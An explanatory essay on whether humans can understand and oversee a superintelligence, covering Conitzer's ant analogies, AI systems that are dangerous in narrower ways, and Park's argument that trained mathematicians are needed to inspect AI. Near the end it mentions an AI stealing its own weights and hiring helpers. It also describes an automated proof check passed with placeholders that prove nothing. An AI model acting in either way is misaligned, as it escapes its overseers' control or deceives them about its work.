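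These cases are most convincing where they depend least on ants being stupid. The anteater farms show that a goal can have consequences its makers did not foresee, and this can happen to people too. The advice-only case applies less well to people, because they can learn what an infection is and ask follow-up questions, so a machine's advice would be far more useful to them than it is to an ant. A rule that allowed only actions people understood would still block some useful ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and a strict version of the rule would have forbidden it.

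The Council's problem is partly solvable for humans. A farmer in the year 1300 had no opinion on whether anybody should publish his genetic code, but his descendants could learn what a genetic code is and then decide. A superintelligence could likewise explain an option to people and then ask what they want. That would not work for options that humans could never understand, if any exist, or for options that the machine had to take before people had time to learn about them.

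Conitzer gives many caveats, including that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. He assumes that it is technically possible to make AI obey and that nobody enhances human brains to keep up with it. He also accepts that he may have missed some better form of alignment.

### Other machines that could be dangerous

In the second half of the chapter, Conitzer asks why talented researchers work on methods that seem to fail in his stories. He suspects that many of them are imagining a less capable machine, perhaps without noticing.

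AI might surpass people in everything, but by a small enough margin that people could still follow it with effort. Conitzer doubts that humans are near a limit, given how recently they appeared. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let people keep learning, but he is not confident that they can do so indefinitely, noting that people still have a poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

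He thinks a more realistic danger is an AI that is vastly better than people at a few things but worse at others. It might design and release an organism that killed everyone, but be unable to develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for a year. Another AI might become a threat without understanding much, because it imitated people so well and worked so fast. Another might be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself.

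Conitzer's remaining case is a machine that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what human experience is like, just as a scientist who had spent her whole life in a black-and-white room would not know what it is like to see red. People could then keep telling the machine things it did not know, which the ants in the last memoir could not do for the Council.

Several of these machines fit the threat model above, and none of them has to be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Someone can therefore take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still reject the animal comparison. Conitzer thinks that if a machine were that far above humans, people would have to face some of the hardest problems in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts for the machine to discover. If there are, people might feel safer leaving decisions to it, but it could discover that the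 right thing to do was something they would hate.

Conitzer suggests that the task may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term imitates "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems that computer scientists do not expect to solve quickly in every case. They still find usable solutions to many of these problems in practice, and he takes that as a reason not to give up.

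### Losing the people who can check

How much humans can know about a machine also depends on how many people are trained to study it. In *Automation Without Understanding*, a July essay on American research policy, Park (2026) argues that a society without mathematicians "loses part of its power to inspect minds it cannot otherwise comprehend".

Park's best example is a small neural network trained on modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. When researchers analysed the network, they found that it had turned addition into rotation, as if it moved a hand round by nine hours and then by five more. It did this with Fourier transforms, a standard mathematical tool that nobody had taught it. The researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier transforms.

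Another example comes from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper checking the argument and explained that people had needed to discuss, simplify and improve it. Attempts to check the proof by computer also depended on experts. One automated attempt filled gaps with placeholders that the checking program accepted although they proved nothing. Another succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results that the proof relies on.

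Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He wants independent public institutions to evaluate AI systems, and the systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check. He acknowledges that a proof can be valid even when its premises are false or the question was badly worded.

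His examples show that inspection needs expertise, but not how much. A few people decoded the modular arithmetic network, so a country that trained fewer mathematicians would probably still have enough to repeat that work. Future AI systems may do more of the inspecting, but somebody would then have to judge whether those systems are reliable. Training a mathematician takes years, so a country that found it had too few could not quickly make up the shortage.

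### Whether unthinkable thoughts matter

Another reader in the 2022 debate supported the LessWrong commenter who saw no practical importance in whether some thoughts are forever beyond humans. This reader argued that if an AI became powerful enough to destroy humanity, it would not matter whether it differed from people in kind or only in degree.

They are largely right for the purpose of judging the danger. None of the seven steps requires an idea that no human could understand. A system could steal its own weights and hire helpers using methods that any engineer would recognise the next day.

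Whether humans can learn any idea given enough time matters more when people choose a remedy. If they can, forcing a superintelligence to wait and explain itself would eventually let them supervise everything it proposed. If there are some ideas they can never learn, no delay would be long enough for them to understand the plans that depend on those ideas. They would have to reject those plans, including any that would have cured a disease, or approve them without understanding why they should work.
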